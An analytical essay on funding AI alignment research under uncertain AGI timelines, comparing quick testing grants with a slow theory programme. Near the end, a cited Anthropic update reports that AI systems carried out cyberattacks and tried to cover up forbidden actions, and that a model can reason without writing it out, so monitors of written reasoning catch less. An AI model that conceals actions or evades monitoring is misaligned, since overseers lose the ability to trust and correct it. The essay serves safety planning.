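| Forecast | Milestone | q, January 2029 | q, January 2037 | Break-even, r = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, quoted by Ord | Matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 0.72 | 0.24 | 3.0 |
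| Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | 0.8 or more | Over 0.5 | Under 2 |
| Ord | Could take over; doubles rate of progress | About 0.9 | Just over 0.5 | About 1.8 |
| Experts, Forecasting Research Institute | Beats strong professionals in every non-physical occupation | Near 1 | Over 0.8 | Under 1.25 |

For Kokotajlo's newer view, suppose the chance of arrival is 50 per cent by January 2029 and 90 per cent by January 2037, though the second figure is invented. The break-even ratio would then be 5 if r is zero and about 2.6 if r is 0.1.

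Premise 4 is therefore true of the theory programme under Kokotajlo's forecasts, borderline under Ord's and false under the expert panel's. For the testing projects, it is false in every row of the table. The choice of forecast also affects the funding decision less than it affects the predicted arrival date of the AI. Median dates range from 2028 to 2050, but most of the break-even ratios lie between 1 and 3.

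### How much the forecasts move

A funder making an eight-year commitment also needs to know whether today's forecast is likely to change by next year. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland have the best-documented record of forecasts. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland, 2026) lists both men's medians for the arrival of AGI, which they now define as AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The last row below subtracts a year and a half from both medians, because *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports that both moved earlier by that much in the spring.

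| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Kokotajlo's median forecast was as late as 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020. Lifland's shifted by 29 years between 2021 and April 2025, then moved four years in the opposite direction, then reversed again.

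FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026) tracked prominent forecasters who had published at least two precise forecasts. Most of them moved their dates earlier from 2023 to 2025, but during 2025 only Benjamin Todd did, while several moved theirs later. Everyone who revised a forecast between January and April 2026 moved it earlier. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, because their forecasts should already include any change they can foresee. When forecasters move together and then reverse together, they are probably reacting to the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent forecasters.

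Nikola Jurkovic's revisions show how changing timelines could affect whether a grant's results come too late. At the end of 2024, Jurkovic's median forecast for when AI could do 95 per cent of the remote work that existed in 2022 was the end of 2027. FutureSearch recorded that during 2025 the median moved from about three years away to about four, or roughly 2029. In November 2026 Jurkovic moved it back to about the end of 2027, assuming no deliberate slowdown, and gave METR's report on Anthropic as the main reason.

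A four-year alignment project that started in January 2025 would have results due at the end of 2028. A funder who supported it only if it would finish before Jurkovic's median would have cut it at the start, restored it later in 2025 and cut it again in November 2026, without learning anything about the project. Each revision to the median may have been a reasonable response to the evidence. The problem is the funder's rule, because under it a modest change in probability leads to a complete change in funding.

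The change in q would have been much smaller. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes, each year of the next presidential term has about 9 percentage points of probability. Shifting a curve that steep by two years changes q by less than 20 points. That is enough to change a project's place in a funder's ranking, but seldom enough to make a clearly worthwhile project worthless.

### Why the dates are so sensitive

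One of the AI Futures Project's methods for predicting when an Automated Coder will arrive is simple enough to work through by hand. An Automated Coder is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up the company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so the forecasters track uplift minus 1 and assume it keeps doubling at a steady pace.

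In August 2026, Kokotajlo's central estimates were a current uplift of 2, an uplift of 20 at the Automated Coder milestone, and a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1. Uplift minus 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive around May 2028.

Nobody knows today's uplift well. A survey of Anthropic staff gave an average of 4, and Kokotajlo treats 1.04, from a METR study, as something like a lower bound. The same calculation gives 13 months starting from 4 and about 45 starting from 1.04. Uncertainty about today's uplift can therefore move the predicted date from autumn 2027 to spring 2030, even if the doubling continues.

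The project's full model is more elaborate, and the project also makes predictions from AI companies' revenue and from the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. The three methods gave similar dates, which Kokotajlo took as a reason to be somewhat more confident. But the same few people chose the inputs to all three, and they acknowledge that they may have unconsciously favored inputs that fit their existing views.

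Shorter-range forecasts have also become outdated quickly. In the spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026, measured by the time a human expert needs. The experts' median answer was 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes, with more than seven months of the year left. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) describes a mid-January forecast of software ability that already looked too conservative by early March. Both forecasts underestimated AI, which is a reason to take the shorter timelines seriously. They do not show that the long-range dates are wrong by the same proportion, since progress on software tasks may be faster than progress on the other things that transformation requires.

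### Planning with a broad timeline

Ord recommends holding a broad distribution over timelines instead of choosing between short and long ones, for two reasons. First, well-informed people from different fields disagree, and anyone who adopts a narrow range of dates has to assume that the people outside it are very unlikely to be seeing things more clearly. Second, the experts' own distributions are already broad. In the forecast Ord quotes, Kokotajlo's 80 per cent interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra forecast when remote jobs would be automated, and their medians were far apart but their distributions overlapped a good deal. Ord suggests that a mixture of the three would be a reasonable view.

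If we give equal weight to Kokotajlo, Ord and the expert panel in the table above, and treat the panel's first figure as 1, the average in-time probability q is about 0.87 for January 2029 and 0.51 for January 2037. The break-even ratio is then 1.7. Replacing Kokotajlo's figure for January 2029 with 0.5, and reducing his 2037 figure in the same proportion, lowers the ratio only to 1.6. That revision would have alarmed a funder who followed Kokotajlo alone, but it hardly changes the decision of one who averages. The three forecasts are for different milestones, so the exact figures deserve little trust, but the averaging keeps the ratio stable and would still do so if the milestones were better defined.

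Instead of weighting the forecasts equally, a funder might reasonably give more weight to people with better information or better records. METR saw internal data that most forecasters have not seen, and a panel that answered in May could not consider evidence from November. Ord's argument is still a reason not to give anyone all the weight.

A broader timeline does not always favour slow research either. If the median stays the same, a broader timeline puts more probability on both the next two years and the 2040s and beyond. The testing projects are then less likely to finish in time, while AI is more likely to arrive late enough for the theory programme to matter.

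Ord warns against two misuses of the uncertainty about AI timelines. A government minister who hears that experts cannot rule out a late arrival may plan for one, like a mayor who ignores a 20 per cent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Others may wait for the uncertainty to clear, which will probably not happen until the events are under way.

The formula also counts a result as useful from its adoption until transformative AI arrives, though it may go out of date sooner. Ord points out that nine years before the essay there were no large language models, the kind of system behind today's chatbots. If transformative AI arrives in 2038, developers may learn very little about the systems they have by then from a success rate that the testing team measured on the models of 2028. A quick project can finish well before transformative AI arrives and still be out of date by then,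 in which case its V is lower if transformative AI arrives late than if it arrives early.

### Which event is the deadline

Two of Ord's markers for the arrival of transformative AI, the ability to take over and mass permanent unemployment, could be years apart, so the arrival may not be the single moment assumed so far.

*AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) sets out a plan under which the US and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview about the plan, describe a pause in the mid-2030s at AI that outperforms top human experts. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans still have jobs. In that scenario, the theory programme's results, due in January 2037, would come after expert-level AI and mass unemployment but three years before superintelligence.

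The most important deadline for alignment research is set by the first system whose misalignment people could not correct. Before then, a developer who discovers bad behaviour can withdraw the system and retrain it. Afterwards, it would be too late for the theory to help anyone. The research has to be finished somewhat before that system arrives, because the developer needs a theory of generalisation before training it. Mass unemployment might disrupt the theory team's work or its funding, but it would not make the theory useless.

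Many published forecasts are of something earlier than that deadline. An Automated Coder might not be capable of taking over, though its arrival would be a sign that faster progress may follow. How much time a funder should add depends on the speed of takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In the AI Futures Project's model, going from Automated Coder to superintelligence takes about 1 year with Kokotajlo's inputs, or 1.75 years if only the speed at which AI gets better at choosing research directions is changed to Lifland's lower estimate. According to the group's August update, automated hardware research would make very long takeoffs less likely still. An extra year or two could help a late testing project finish in time, but it would do little for a theory programme due in 2037 if the Automated Coder arrives in 2028.

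AI's spread through the economy is much slower. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that personal computers took about 20 years to go from being invaluable for most jobs to being used in most jobs. It suggests about 10 years for AI, perhaps less because AI can help organise its own adoption. If human-level AI came in 2030, the economic transformation might not be complete until 2040. The theory programme would produce results in time if the deadline were full economic transformation, but probably too late if it were the point when AI becomes capable of seizing control. The second deadline is the better one for a funder to use, because a misaligned system would not have to wait for businesses to adopt it.

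A slow takeoff would also make the deadline less strict. Results that arrive a year into a three-year takeoff could still improve the later systems, so the project would keep much of its value despite being late. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* sets out an argument that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it. If so, a theory team that was still funded during takeoff would be working in the most productive years, and a funder who had closed it down earlier would have to rebuild it in a hurry.

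A pause could move the deadline by much more. Since August, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have assumed that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, and Jurkovic's latest median assumes no deliberate slowdown. A funder who uses such forecasts has to add the chance of a slowdown separately. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of a pause that starts early enough and lasts long enough for both projects to finish, and that the original figures of 0.72 and 0.37 apply if there is no such pause. The quick project's q becomes 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.72, or 0.776, and the slow one's becomes 0.496. The break-even ratio drops from 1.95 to 1.56.

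The chance of a pause depends largely on whether rival countries could verify each other's compliance. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord says that people dismiss verification too quickly, and mentions physical inspections, matched reductions in computing power, and chips that report their location. Kokotajlo and colleagues present their plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, and Kokotajlo told his interviewers that he does not expect people to solve the alignment problems in time.

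If governments did adopt such a plan, slow research could no longer miss the deadline, because the pause that Rodriguez and Cox describe can continue indefinitely while alignment remains unsolved. Each year the theory programme saved would shorten by a year the time governments had to keep the pause in place.

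## Whether effort counts for more if AI comes soon

The break-even ratios so far assume that a result is equally valuable whenever transformative AI arrives, as long as it is in use by then. But a safer training method might prevent more harm if AI arrives in 2030, when few people have prepared, than if it arrives in 2045, when a larger field has had time to find alternatives. Premise 5, that the quick projects are worth more, relies partly on this difference.

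A funder can allow for it by weighting each arrival date by its probability times its leverage. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Arrival | Probability | Leverage | Probability × leverage | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 6 | 1.2 | 60% |
| 2035 | 40% | 1.5 | 0.6 | 30% |
| 2045 | 40% | 0.5 | 0.2 | 10% |

Arrival in 2030 has only a one-in-five chance, but with leverage included it gets more weight than the other two dates together. The testing projects, in use by January 2029, are in time for all three dates, while the theory programme, in use in January 2037, is in time only for 2045. If late results are worthless, the theory programme keeps 40 per cent of its value when the dates are weighted by probability alone, so its results have to be 2.5 times as valuable as those of the testing projects to make up for the delay. With leverage included, it keeps 10 per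 cent and its results have to be ten times as valuable.

High leverage only helps projects that can finish in time. The testing projects could not finish by the end of 2027, so high leverage would not favour them if that were the early date.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* explains why an hour of work can be worth more in some years than in others.

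The main reason to wait is what Ord calls nearsightedness. The further away a threat is, the harder it is to tell what form it will take and what would help. Ord imagines someone who spends a decade making self-improving AI safer and then learns that a different part of AI mattered more, that mainstream researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy was a better route. Someone who started later would have known better what to work on. The theory programme runs this risk, because five years of theorems about today's neural networks may be worth little if developers replace those networks with something else in 2032.

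Other kinds of work gain from an early start. Course setting means finding out that a field is working on the wrong things and redirecting it, which saves more effort the sooner it happens. Self-improvement means becoming more capable in a lasting way, such as by earning a degree or running an organisation better. Growth means using labour now to get more labour later, by investing money or recruiting people. Ord thinks one early hour of movement building could well produce a hundred hours of later work, though a movement that grows too fast may lose its values or collapse.

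These effects could be large. Ord found it plausible that research on specific risks done in 2014 had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later, and that growth or course setting was worth ten times as much if done early. Ord therefore recommended more growth and course setting over the following decade, and more research on specific risks in the decades after that.

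That advice assumed that most of the risk from AI was 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey in which the median expert expected roughly human-level AI in 2040. The decade of groundwork ended in 2024, and Ord's median for transformative AI is now 2038. On Ord's schedule, it is now time for specific research. Nearsightedness is probably less of a problem too, since researchers can now experiment on systems that may resemble the dangerous ones.

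Serial depth, the last of Ord's reasons to start early, matters most for long agendas. Some steps have to follow one another, and extra staff can't shorten such a sequence. Suppose that five of the theory programme's eight years are serial and several teams can share the other three. Three teams would finish in six years, and ten would still need 5.3. A funder who wanted the theory by January 2035 could wait until 2029 and then pay for three teams, but if the work started in 2031, no amount of money would be enough.

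If only two of the eight years were serial, three teams would need four years. The funder could wait until 2031, learn more about timelines and the problem, and still have the theory by January 2035. This would cost no more than funding one team for eight years, because one team working for two years and three teams working for another two also add up to eight team-years.

Ord was less certain about serial depth than about the other factors. The examples in the business literature seemed to involve a couple of years at most, and Ord could not tell how the benefit of starting early compared with the risk of working on the wrong problem. A funder considering the theory programme could ask the team which steps depend on earlier ones. If most steps do, the case for starting now is much stronger than if the team just has a lot of work to do.

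Ord also made an exception for early research that helps with course setting or growth, for example by showing whether a risk is credible or by attracting academics to it. The theory programme's first 18 months might qualify if its list of failed ideas saves other teams from trying them.

### Diminishing returns

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) replied that uncertainty about when AI will come adds a reason to do direct research early. Only people working now can prepare for AI that comes soon, while many others will be able to prepare for AI that comes late. If AI comes soon, people will have done less work in total, so each extra piece of work will have counted for more.

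The argument assumes diminishing returns. Cotton-Barratt expects that when researchers have very little idea how hard a problem is, their chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total work. Going from 10 to 20 researcher-years then helps as much as going from 100 to 200, so one extra researcher-year helps a field that has had 10 about ten times as much as one that has had 100.

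Cotton-Barratt compared AI arriving within 20 years, S for soon, with AI arriving 20 to 70 years away, L for later. In a model that counts only the direct value of research, extra work on S is worth this many times as much as extra work on L:

[p(S) ÷ p(L)] × [n(S) ÷ n(L)] × [r(L) ÷ r(S)]

Here p is the probability of the scenario, and n is the relevance of today's work to it, which accounts for nearsightedness. r is the total work that people will have done by the time they need a solution. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, where Cotton-Barratt worked, estimated the three ratios. Their median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. They thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, but on these figures extra work on early AI was about three times as valuable as extra work on late AI.

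Cotton-Barratt's growth model gives the opposite answer. It assumes that work attracts more work, so someone who increases a field's total effort by 1 per cent today leaves it 1 per cent larger permanently. Under logarithmic returns, that increase is worth the same whenever the deadline comes. The comparison then depends only on the probabilities and the amount of past work. The median guess was that late AI had already received three times as much work as early AI. Multiplying the probability ratio of 0.22 by 3 gives 0.66, so in this model work on late AI is about 1.5 times as valuable as work on early AI.

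Cotton-Barratt built the models to err in different directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Some of the input ratios were estimated by only five people, who disagreed widely. In the direct-value model, combining the lowest answer to each question gives 0.12, and combining the highest gives 153.

Rough current numbers still favour work aimed at early arrival, but by less. Ord gives transformative AI about a one-in-five chance of coming within five years, so if "soon" means by about 2031, the ratio of early to late probability is 0.25. Suppose the field's effort grows by 25 per cent a year, and take 2038 as the date of a late arrival. The field would then do about nine times as much work from 2027 to 2038 as from 2027 to 2030. If today's work is equally relevant to both cases, work aimed at early arrival is more than twice as valuable as work aimed at late arrival. With 10 per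 cent growth, the advantage falls to about 15 per cent. Counting work done before 2027 would reduce both figures.

The field may also prepare more for early AI than it used to. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt suspected that people avoided preparing for it because they feared looking silly if AI did not arrive early. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says that people who already work on AI's risks are hedging strongly against early arrival, and may even be betting on it, while governments and the wider world do too little. If Ord is right, alignment researchers neglect early arrival less than we would infer from a count of the years alone.

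Another problem with applying the formula to slow research is that it adds up work from different years as if it were interchangeable. The theory programme needs ten years before its results can be used, so Cotton-Barratt's point that only people working now can meet an early deadline applies to it even when the deadline is 2037.

### Forethought's three dates

Forethought's January 2026 note accepts that early AI arrival is more neglected and describes other ways it differs from late arrival. It compares three dates by which AI systems might take over all AI research and development.

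If transformative AI arrives by the end of 2027, one of today's leading American companies will very likely develop it, in a world much like the present one. Better software will probably drive a rapid takeoff. People worried about AI safety will be rich from their investments in AI companies, but will have too little time to spend most of the money well.

By the end of 2035, China has a substantial chance of leading, and governments and businesses have had a decade to get used to AI. Takeoff is probably slower. By the end of 2045, China and the United States are about equally likely to lead, and safety researchers have had 20 more years to work out what to do. They may have fewer good ways to spend money, because the field is crowded or the important decisions are being made in China.

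Forethought calculates the leverage of work against an AI takeover as the reduction in takeover risk multiplied by the value of a future without takeover. Preventing a takeover is worth less if a dictator or a great war would ruin the future anyway. Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill each estimated the value of a future without takeover as a product of four probabilities. Each probability assumes that the outcomes in the rows above it went well.

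| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding control by fewer than 20 people | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Enough power for people with good values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
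| Published product | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |

The last of the four probabilities covers dangers such as people fixing their values too early, or groups with different values failing to reach a bargain. Multiplying the four probabilities together gives a future that is 29 per cent more valuable if AI arrives in 2035 than if it arrives in 2027 on Taylor's numbers, and 54 per cent more valuable on MacAskill's. Forethought summarises this as 30 to 50 per cent. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario.

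Most of the advantage of 2035 over 2027 comes from the least certain rows, those on values and reflection. Taylor calls the numbers for both "illegible guesses", and MacAskill is particularly unsure about reflection. If those two rows were the same at every date, the advantage would shrink to about 4 per cent for Taylor and 6 per cent for MacAskill. Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main reason the value of the future is lower on short timelines, but that row by itself makes 2035 only 5 per cent better than 2027 for Taylor and 8 per cent for MacAskill.

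The published product for 2045 also seems to be wrong. It is given as 0.14, but Taylor's four figures multiply to about 0.157. Correcting this reduces the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93 per cent to about 75 per cent, so 2035 still comes out best.

Taylor and MacAskill put little trust in their numbers. They had expected longer timelines to look better, and changed their minds partly because China is more likely to lead if timelines are longer. They write that they could easily have ranked short timelines first if they had made the estimates on a different day. They care more about the general point that the calculation should include the value of the future.

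### Why funders and researchers may differ

The other half of the calculation is how much risk someone can remove, which Forethought says depends on what that person has to offer. For work against takeover, it thinks leverage is highest on timelines of 2 to 10 years, toward the short end for people who can do direct work and toward the long end for funders.

An experienced researcher can start on an urgent problem right away, but funders need time to turn money into salaries, teams and equipment. Forethought doubts that a field with a year or two left could usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars. With more time, funders can build organisations and train people. A slower takeoff might also give them a long time to pay for human-level AI researchers that people can still control. Money would go much further there than in hiring people, because an AI system that can do a job can be copied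 as often as the budget allows.

This argument applies less to small funders. A funder who can afford one theory programme or five testing projects doesn't need to find a use for tens of billions. If five good testing teams are ready to start, that funder may have as much leverage on short timelines as a researcher does.

The theory programme would miss 2035 by more than a year, so accepting the 2035 focus does not support funding it. The next table shows how many times as valuable as the testing projects a slow project has to be. It uses the first table's probabilities (20, 40 and 40 per cent) and counts late results as worthless. The last row uses rough midpoints of Forethought's values for the future, with the 2027 value standing in for 2030, and assumes that effort removes the same amount of risk at each date.

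| Leverage in 2030, 2035 and 2045 | Slow project in use by January 2033 | Theory programme, January 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.25 | 2.5 |
| 6, 1.5 and 0.5 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 1, 1.4 and 0.8 | 1.2 | 3.4 |

Moving leverage towards 2035 slightly helps a project whose results take six years to be used, but hurts one whose results take ten. Forethought's finding therefore supports medium-length research, or finishing the theory programme two years sooner, more than it supports very long grants in general.

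It may also be an argument for saving money, because part of a funder's leverage in the 2035 scenario comes from future AI systems that can do research, and money already spent on an eight-year grant can't pay for them. Forethought reports that the effective altruism community, which supplies much of the field's funding and staff, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year. At those rates, money would grow twofold to sixfold over eight years. But if the whole field grows equally fast and returns are logarithmic, the larger sum achieves no more in 2035 than the smaller one does now. Saving achieves more only if the funder's money grows faster than the field or if better uses for it appear.

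Other work, such as preventing coups that use AI, would improve a future without takeover. Forethought concludes that this work, by contrast, probably has the most leverage if AI is more than ten years away, because humanity is then more likely to survive to benefit from it. Alignment research mostly aims to prevent takeover, so this argument gives little support to funding the theory programme.

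### Whether work for short timelines transfers

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research replied to Ord's *Broad Timelines* that most people should focus on short timelines. Greenblatt adds in a footnote that "most people" might mean most of the field's labour, weighted by quality. He agrees with much of the essay, but puts the chance of full automation of AI research within two and a half years at about 25 per cent and thinks effort has more leverage if timelines are short.

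Neglect is only one of Greenblatt's reasons. If AI arrives early, less will have changed by then, so people can fit their plans to the situation more closely. They also tend to think better about concrete, nearby problems. Nikola Jurkovic's *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines*, from December 2024, gives a partial test of the claim about planning, because it made predictions about two years ahead. It predicted that AI agents would be handling coding tasks of several days by the end of 2026, which was close. It also predicted that the US government would lock down the leading AI companies in late 2026, with oversight bordering on nationalisation, and it advised safety researchers to stay out of debt and avoid drugs so that they could get security clearances. The government has not taken control of the companies.

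Greenblatt also argues that short timelines are riskier and that riskier worlds usually offer more leverage, but admits that this depends on how high the risk is. Nobody can reduce a 5 per cent risk of takeover by more than 5 points, and if takeover is almost certain, one more project may make no difference. In a simple logistic model, where each unit of effort shifts the odds by the same proportion, leverage is highest at a risk of 50 per cent and equally low at 10 and 90. The early arrival of AI therefore raises leverage if it moves the risk from 10 per cent to 50, but lowers leverage if it moves the risk from 50 to 90.

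A reader with the same worry asked Jurkovic whether the outcome was already settled if AGI was so close. A reply under the post conceded that a close deadline might make progress harder, but said each additional person would make up a larger share of the total effort.

Greenblatt's most important claim for a funder is that work aimed at short timelines will probably remain useful if timelines turn out to be long, whereas work aimed at long timelines does less well in practice if AI comes early. If so, wrongly preparing for AI to come early is a less serious mistake than wrongly preparing for it to come late.

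Suppose AI is equally likely to come early or late. The testing projects are worth 1 if it comes early and t if it comes late, where t is the share of their value that transfers. The theory programme is worth nothing if AI comes early and V if it comes late. The two are equally good when V = 1 + t, so the theory has to be worth 2 if all of the testing projects' value transfers, and 1.2 if only a fifth does. At even odds, then, transfer can at most double what the theory has to be worth, compared with no transfer.

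How much of a project's value transfers depends on what it produces. People who learn to run careful experiments on AI systems, and anyone they train, can still use that skill in 2037. Forethought agrees that direct work for early arrival builds a research community that could move on to other problems. A success rate measured on 2028 models may not transfer at all. Cotton-Barratt expected work for early arrival to make more assumptions about the kind of AI people would build, in order to solve at least some cases in time. Results that rest on such assumptions fail when the technology changes. Greenblatt gave no examples of transfer in either direction, so the claim rests on an experienced researcher's impression.

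A funder can increase transfer when designing grants. Requiring the testing team to publish its tools and train two new researchers will preserve more of the grant's value if AI arrives late. This fits Ord's observation that nearsightedness affects general-purpose resources least, because people can apply them to whatever turns out to matter. Transfer is harder to arrange for the theory programme if AI arrives early, because it depends on whether AI systems could use a half-finished theory.

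Even if Greenblatt is right, the conclusion applies to most of the effort, not all of it. Greenblatt's advice to researchers is also close to Forethought's, since both want people who can start now to focus on scenarios where AI arrives early. They disagree more about how much of the work should go towards improving a future without takeover, which Greenblatt calls the most appealing counterargument.

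### If only a year is left

Jurkovic (2026) gives the most urgent advice in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, written after METR reported faster progress at Anthropic. Jurkovic now thinks the median date for superintelligence may be early 2028 if nobody slows development. Others have shortened their timelines too. Mowshowitz lists Patel as expecting superintelligence by 2030, but notes that many people remain sceptical.

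Jurkovic argues that if the leading company fails to solve alignment during an intelligence explosion, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or drastic slowdown within the next 6 to 12 months. Jurkovic thinks most people doing nontechnical AI safety work are pursuing plans unlikely to produce results that soon, and should switch to plans that could. The options are to persuade AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments, to lobby California for a law or executive order, and, if a much more serious AI incident occurs, to lobby the federal government.

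Jurkovic recommends that technical people outside the companies prepare the ground for a pause by measuring AI progress, the automation of AI research and how companies divide their computing power. They could also work inside companies as independent assessors, looking for evidence of misalignment and hidden capabilities. Jurkovic still wants some people to work on alignment and on controlling the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence comes soon.

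A version of the testing project that gave a company or regulator evidence of danger within six months would fit this advice much better than the 18-month version, even if its measurements were less precise. But Jurkovic was mainly advising people on how to spend their time. The people best suited to lobbying California are rarely the people who would develop a theory of generalisation, so lobbying and theoretical research compete for money more than for staff.

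Campaigning for a pause and funding slow research also help each other. Suppose a campaign adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a pause long enough for both grants. Under the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes, the theory programme's chance of being in time then rises from 24 per cent to about 32, and the testing projects' chance rises from 72 to about 75. The theory programme's expected value rises by almost a third, and that of the testing projects by 4 per cent. A funder who pays for such a campaign has more reason to want slow research under way, because a pause is useful only if somebody uses the time.

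Jurkovic's median also leaves about half of the probability after early 2028. In the 2024 post, Jurkovic accepted that some bets on long timelines are worthwhile, but said that people should discount them compared with how promising they would look if AGI were 20 years away. A funder could follow the one-year advice by delaying the theory programme instead of refusing it. On the forecast that Ord quotes, starting a year later would lower the programme's chance of being in time from 24 per cent to about 21 per cent. If late results are worthless and the same team is still available a year from now, the programme would lose about an eighth of its expected value.

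## Whether neglected long-term agendas deserve extra weight

So far the comparison between quick and slow projects has depended on dates, but Premise 5 also depends on how many people already work on each research direction. Defenders of slow research often say that it is neglected, that the next dollar therefore does more good there, and that it would fail for different reasons than mainstream work. The first claim can be true without the other two. If nobody is working on a fiftieth way to monitor today's models, that idea is neglected, but it would probably fail whenever the other 49 did. An idea can also be neglected because it is bad, in which case the next dollar would do little good there.

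### When neglect raises the value of a grant

Under the logarithmic returns that Cotton-Barratt expects, each doubling of the work on an agenda is worth the same amount. Call that amount D, and let n be the researcher-years of work so far. One more researcher-year is then worth an amount proportional to D ÷ n, so a neglected agenda compares with a crowded one as follows:

[D(neglected) ÷ D(crowded)] × [n(crowded) ÷ n(neglected)]

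Suppose the crowded agenda has had 200 researcher-years and the neglected one has had 10.

| A doubling of the neglected agenda is worth | The next researcher-year there is worth |
|---|---|
| As much as a doubling of the crowded one | 20 times as much |
| A fifth as much | 4 times as much |
| A twentieth as much | The same |
| A fiftieth as much | 0.4 times as much |

Neglect favours an agenda only while the gap in size is bigger than the gap in quality, and a short timeline means it must be bigger by a wider margin. On the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord quotes, the theory programme had to be worth three times as much as the testing projects if late results are worthless. With a twentyfold gap in size, it meets that requirement if doubling its agenda is worth at least 15 per cent as much as doubling theirs.

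If everyone allocated money and effort perfectly, people would move between agendas until an extra researcher-year was equally valuable in each. A funder would then gain nothing by favouring a small agenda, because it would already be the right size. Giving neglected work extra weight therefore makes sense only if there is some reason to think the field has underinvested in it.

A funder can favour a neglected agenda without being sure that the field is wrong to neglect it. Suppose the next researcher-year there would be worth 20 times as much as one on the crowded agenda if the two agendas were equally good. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they are and a 90 per cent chance that the neglected one is useless, that year is still worth twice as much on average. At 5 per cent, the advantage disappears. A funder that picks the most promising of thirty neglected agendas will tend to pick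 one it overrates, so its estimate of 10 per cent may be too high.

Logarithmic returns can also be the wrong model for an agenda that has barely begun. If a theory needs five people for eight years before it is useful, one person working alone may achieve almost nothing. The funder should then compare whole programmes instead of single researcher-years.

### Where the field puts its people

Most technical AI safety researchers run experiments on current models, and far fewer work on theory. But an agenda can gain researchers quickly. When Robert Wiblin interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, a founder of mechanistic interpretability (the study of what computations a neural network performs), the field had hundreds of researchers, up from a handful five years earlier. If a handful means 5, hundreds means 300, and headcount is a proxy for past work, an extra researcher counted for about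 60 times as much at the start of those five years as at the end.

That growth took less time than the theory programme would. A funder who awards an eight-year grant because an agenda is neglected may find by year five that it is crowded, and that other teams would have proved the same theorems without the grant. But the early grant may have attracted those teams.

Interpretability researchers are moving away from the most ambitious version of their agenda. Google DeepMind's team announced a turn to pragmatic work, and a year later *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic. The Anthropic team's main aim was to understand neural networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now focuses more on research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

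According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who monitor its written reasoning may catch less. Anthropic therefore wants tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly. Lindsey adds that AI systems have carried out cyberattacks on real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and that investigators need to know what those systems were computing at the time.

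The team still does basic research on how models generalise, which is what the theory programme studies. A funder who counts only people whose work is labelled "theory" would miss this team and overstate how neglected the programme is.

Training programmes give an earlier signal than headcounts, because they show where people may be working in a few years. In *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships* (2026), Garg collected the projects and mentors listed by four programmes (MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp) and labelled each by research theme. Garg treats every project as a bet on the next generation of researchers. A funder could repeat the count each year to see which themes are growing, but would need to allow for a bias against slow work. These fellowships last months, and a mentor with an eight-year agenda may have no part of it that a newcomer could finish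 in that time.

### Overlooked and rejected agendas

If Braun is right about incentives, research can be neglected for reasons that have little to do with its merit. In later comments, Braun listed some ambitious work that had seemed worth doing: parts of mechanistic interpretability, the theory of deep learning, agent foundations (the mathematical study of systems that pursue goals) and Steven Byrnes's research on AI that works like a brain. All of it has some funding, but Braun expects that Byrnes could earn at least ten times as much doing less ambitious safety research at an AI company.

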